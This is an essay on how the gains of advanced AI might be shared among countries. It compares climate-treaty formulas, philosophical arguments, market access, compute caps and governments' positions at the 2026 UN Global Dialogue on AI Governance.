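Philosophers have begun to ask what people in other countries are owed. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it, and that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. One of its examples is the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in seventeenth-century London who kept their invention of obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in difficult births. Another is Volvo, which in 1959 let every other carmaker use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties, a design that has saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

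The paper defends the claim with five arguments, based on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. It argues that none is decisive alone but that together they are strong enough in most cases.

But the five arguments support different ways of dividing the gains. If the luck of birth should not matter, equal shares per person seem to follow. If the world economy has treated some countries unjustly, those countries should get more, much as formulas based on past emissions put the burden on those who caused the damage. The human rights argument supports only a minimum. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it loses force once people's basic needs are met, and that it is unclear whether governments or the companies have the duty to meet them.

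In the invented world, AI brings in $40 a year for each Ciran and $7,000 for each Altan without any agreement. Everyone benefits, so a minimal reading of the claim is already satisfied. If AI also undercut Cira's exports, the claim would require that Cirans get at least enough to make up the loss, but it wouldn't settle whether they should get $50 or $500 each beyond that. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh regard how to deliver the benefits as a separate, empirical question and do not offer a plan for it.

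They suggest that technology can help more than money. Mobile phones, for example, spread information and raised incomes in poor countries without the conditions that donors attach to aid. But Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in cash, because people can spend it on AI or on anything else. A government without reliable electricity may well prefer a power station to free access to a chatbot.

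### The case for leaving it to markets

The first of five challenges that Dennis and colleagues raise is that sharing agreements may be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open language models hundreds of millions of times. Prices for using leading models were falling quickly, and most people will never need to build a model to benefit from one. Business groups made a similar case to the UN in July 2026. In AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they said companies were already investing to widen access, and asked governments for supportive policies on infrastructure, skills and data.

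Like Volvo's seat belt, an open model can be copied by everyone, so nobody has to calculate shares of it. Poor countries can also rely on it more than on a promise of future payments, because a model is hard to take back once people have downloaded it.

But even a cheap service can be expensive for the poor. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average yearly income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through a programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of the average income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, but people elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, so even free models would not have reached them.

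Forecasts of what AI will do for poor countries without an agreement vary widely. The World Bank has said that AI could bring them a century's worth of development within a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF estimates that sub-Saharan Africa would gain about 4% over ten years, and only under the right conditions (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). A country would have little need of a formula if it believed the World Bank's forecast, but might want a share of the profits earned elsewhere if it believed the IMF's.

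Markets and open models also spread the use of AI more widely than its ownership. Cirans who use a free model to farm better would gain a benefit that figures for AI income do not include. But the companies that sell chips and computing would keep their profits, and Cira would have no more say than before over what they build next.

### Conditions attached to access

The other four challenges arise when governments try to share. Governments may not be willing to pay, and poor countries may not believe their promises. Wider access may help criminals or hostile states and bring in more developers who cut corners on safety to compete. Leading states may refuse to share whatever they consider strategically valuable, so agreement may be hardest to reach when AI matters most.

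The last challenge is coercion. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also share generously at first, wait until other countries' hospitals and ministries depended on its systems, and then threaten to cut them off, as Alta could do to Cira.

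Safety conditions make this harder to judge, because some of them are justified. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Oxford and other institutions, makes safety part of the definition of benefit sharing. It combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Poorer countries would gain access, and everyone would gain some protection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. Dennis and colleagues point out that the treaty made the world safer but created a lasting inequality between the states with weapons and the rest, which has caused growing resentment.

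### Duties that depend on development

AI proposals borrow most clearly from the climate treaties when they assign duties. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes sharing responsibilities according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". It cites CBDR in the UNFCCC as a precedent, along with the lighter trade rules that the World Trade Organization allows developing countries. The paper comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work, with contributors from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

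Under the group's proposal, the leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of the most advanced models, and affected countries would have a right to supervise them. The group objects that developing countries have to comply with rules they had hardly any part in writing. It cites a UN count of participation in seven recent international initiatives on AI governance. Only seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none.

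The proposal borrows only half of the climate principle. It bases countries' duties on what they can do and leaves out what they did in the past. This avoids the argument over liability that divided governments at Rio. It also makes the duties easier to update as countries' technical capacity changes, which can happen within a few years.

But the three criteria can conflict, and the World Internet Conference doesn't assign them weights. China would owe heavy duties as one of the two leading developers of AI, but lighter ones based on its income per person, which is far below that of the United States. Boran could also use its average income to seek lighter duties, even though it has more than a quarter of the three countries' AI profits. Climate negotiators have argued about China's position for thirty years because their principle doesn't assign weights either.

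Exemptions may also be more dangerous in AI than in climate policy. Excusing Iceland from part of its Kyoto limit made almost no difference to the climate, but the World Internet Conference itself warns that a regulatory gap in one country could become a risk to all. A company could move a dangerous project to the country with the lightest duties, and a single such project might cause a disaster.

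It would be safer to apply the same safety standard everywhere and vary who pays for it. The ozone treaty did nearly this, though it gave poorer countries ten-year delays. Such delays would make little sense for AI, but a fund like the treaty's could pay for inspectors and testing. Countries without advanced developers would have few duties anyway if the duties applied to the most powerful models, wherever they were.

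Other AI proposals resemble climate policy more loosely. The Windfall Clause has an exempt first bracket and rising rates, so it resembles Beynon and Wickstead's progressive formula for climate finance, but both follow the ordinary income tax. The UN's AI fund would depend on voluntary contributions, as most climate funds do, though Dennis and colleagues take their examples from health, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a framework agreement with annexes for governments to negotiate, and would link safety rules to fairer access. The climate convention also has annexes, but they only list countries.

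### Who could use how much computing power

A limit on AI development would most directly raise the question of how to divide a resource among countries. The World Internet Conference calls for coordinated international management of computing power, data and chips, and for a way for governments to suspend hazardous research together in an emergency, but it does not propose national shares. If governments did agree to cap the world's computing power for AI, they would have to divide it, and they could use any of the climate formulas to do so.

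AI computing power is already distributed extremely unequally. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The table compares these percentages with shares based on rough figures for national income and population.

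| Share of permitted computing power (%) | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present use (grandfathering) | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| National income | 26 | 17 | 57 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 |
| Halfway from present use to population | 40 | 16 | 44 |

The American share ranges from 4% to 75% depending on the formula, while China's hardly changes. If the cap on computing power were half of today's total, equal shares per person would require the United States to give up 97% of its computing power and China a little over 40%.

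China would still care which formula governments chose. A country's allowance of carbon dioxide is worth about the same to it whatever its rivals receive. Computing power can bring a military advantage, so governments also compare their share with their rivals'. Grandfathering would leave the United States with five times as much computing power as China, while equal shares per person would give China four times as much as the United States. In either country, a government concerned about security would probably reject the formula that favoured its rival, even if the cap itself made everyone safer.

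The choice of base year would also matter more than it did for emissions, because computing power can grow so quickly. Suppose governments announced that next year's totals would determine the shares. If China doubled its computing power by then and nobody else added any, its share would rise from 15% to 26%. The announcement could set off the build-up the cap was meant to prevent.

Equal shares per person would also spread computing power among nearly 200 countries, many of which lack the staff to monitor its use. Countries could avoid this by selling their permits, as they could have sold spare emission allowances. American and Chinese companies would then keep most of the machines at a small number of sites that inspectors could watch, and the other countries would collect the money. But China would gain little security from the cap if the United States could buy back its whole lead, so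 governments would probably limit the trade.

Governments could limit the computing power used to train any single model instead of capping each country's total. Such a limit would need no national shares. It would bind only the few companies able to reach it, so duties would differ between countries without a list setting them out. Companies behind the frontier could keep advancing until they reached the limit, while it held the leaders in place, somewhat as in contraction and convergence. The country with the leading companies would have the most to lose.

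The United States has so far ruled out binding limits. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release. The order expressly rejects any licensing requirement.

### What governments asked for in 2026

In July 2026, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva gave governments their first chance to discuss such questions in a forum open to all UN members. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups, such as researchers and civil society, put safety first.

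Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Jia Guide, supported "universal benefit and inclusiveness" and asked that the UN remain the main channel for AI governance. He added that countries have a right to choose AI products without taking sides. This presents China as a supplier of AI to developing countries, a role that does not oblige it to share profits or accept heavier duties.

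The joint statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, concludes that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme on which the UN could deliver commitments. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, wanted more than access. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) called for "equitable sharing of AI's benefits" with people across the global South. The statement used "differentiated", a word familiar from the climate talks, to describe AI's effects on poorer countries, not the duties of richer ones.

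The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. In September President Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", which makes it unlikely that his government would accept special duties for leading developers.

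According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found growing agreement that countries need sustained investment, cooperation and access to technology. All the participants could support this because it does not settle who should invest or how much. Climate negotiators reached a similarly open-ended agreement in 1992, when they wrote that developed countries should take the lead.

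Developing countries have since focused more on who makes the rules. At a Security Council session in September, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said these countries could not be reduced to users of technology designed elsewhere. Guterres compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both. With an equal voice, they could propose a formula, but any country could still block it if decisions required consensus.

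Meanwhile the two leading states, the United States and China, are forming their own groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI, had 24 signatories by the end of June. Another American initiative, the AI Opportunity Partnership, brought together 35 countries. A developing country may get better terms by making the two states compete for its support than it would from a UN fund of $3 billion. But what it gets will depend on how much they value that support, so a poor country of little strategic interest may get almost nothing.
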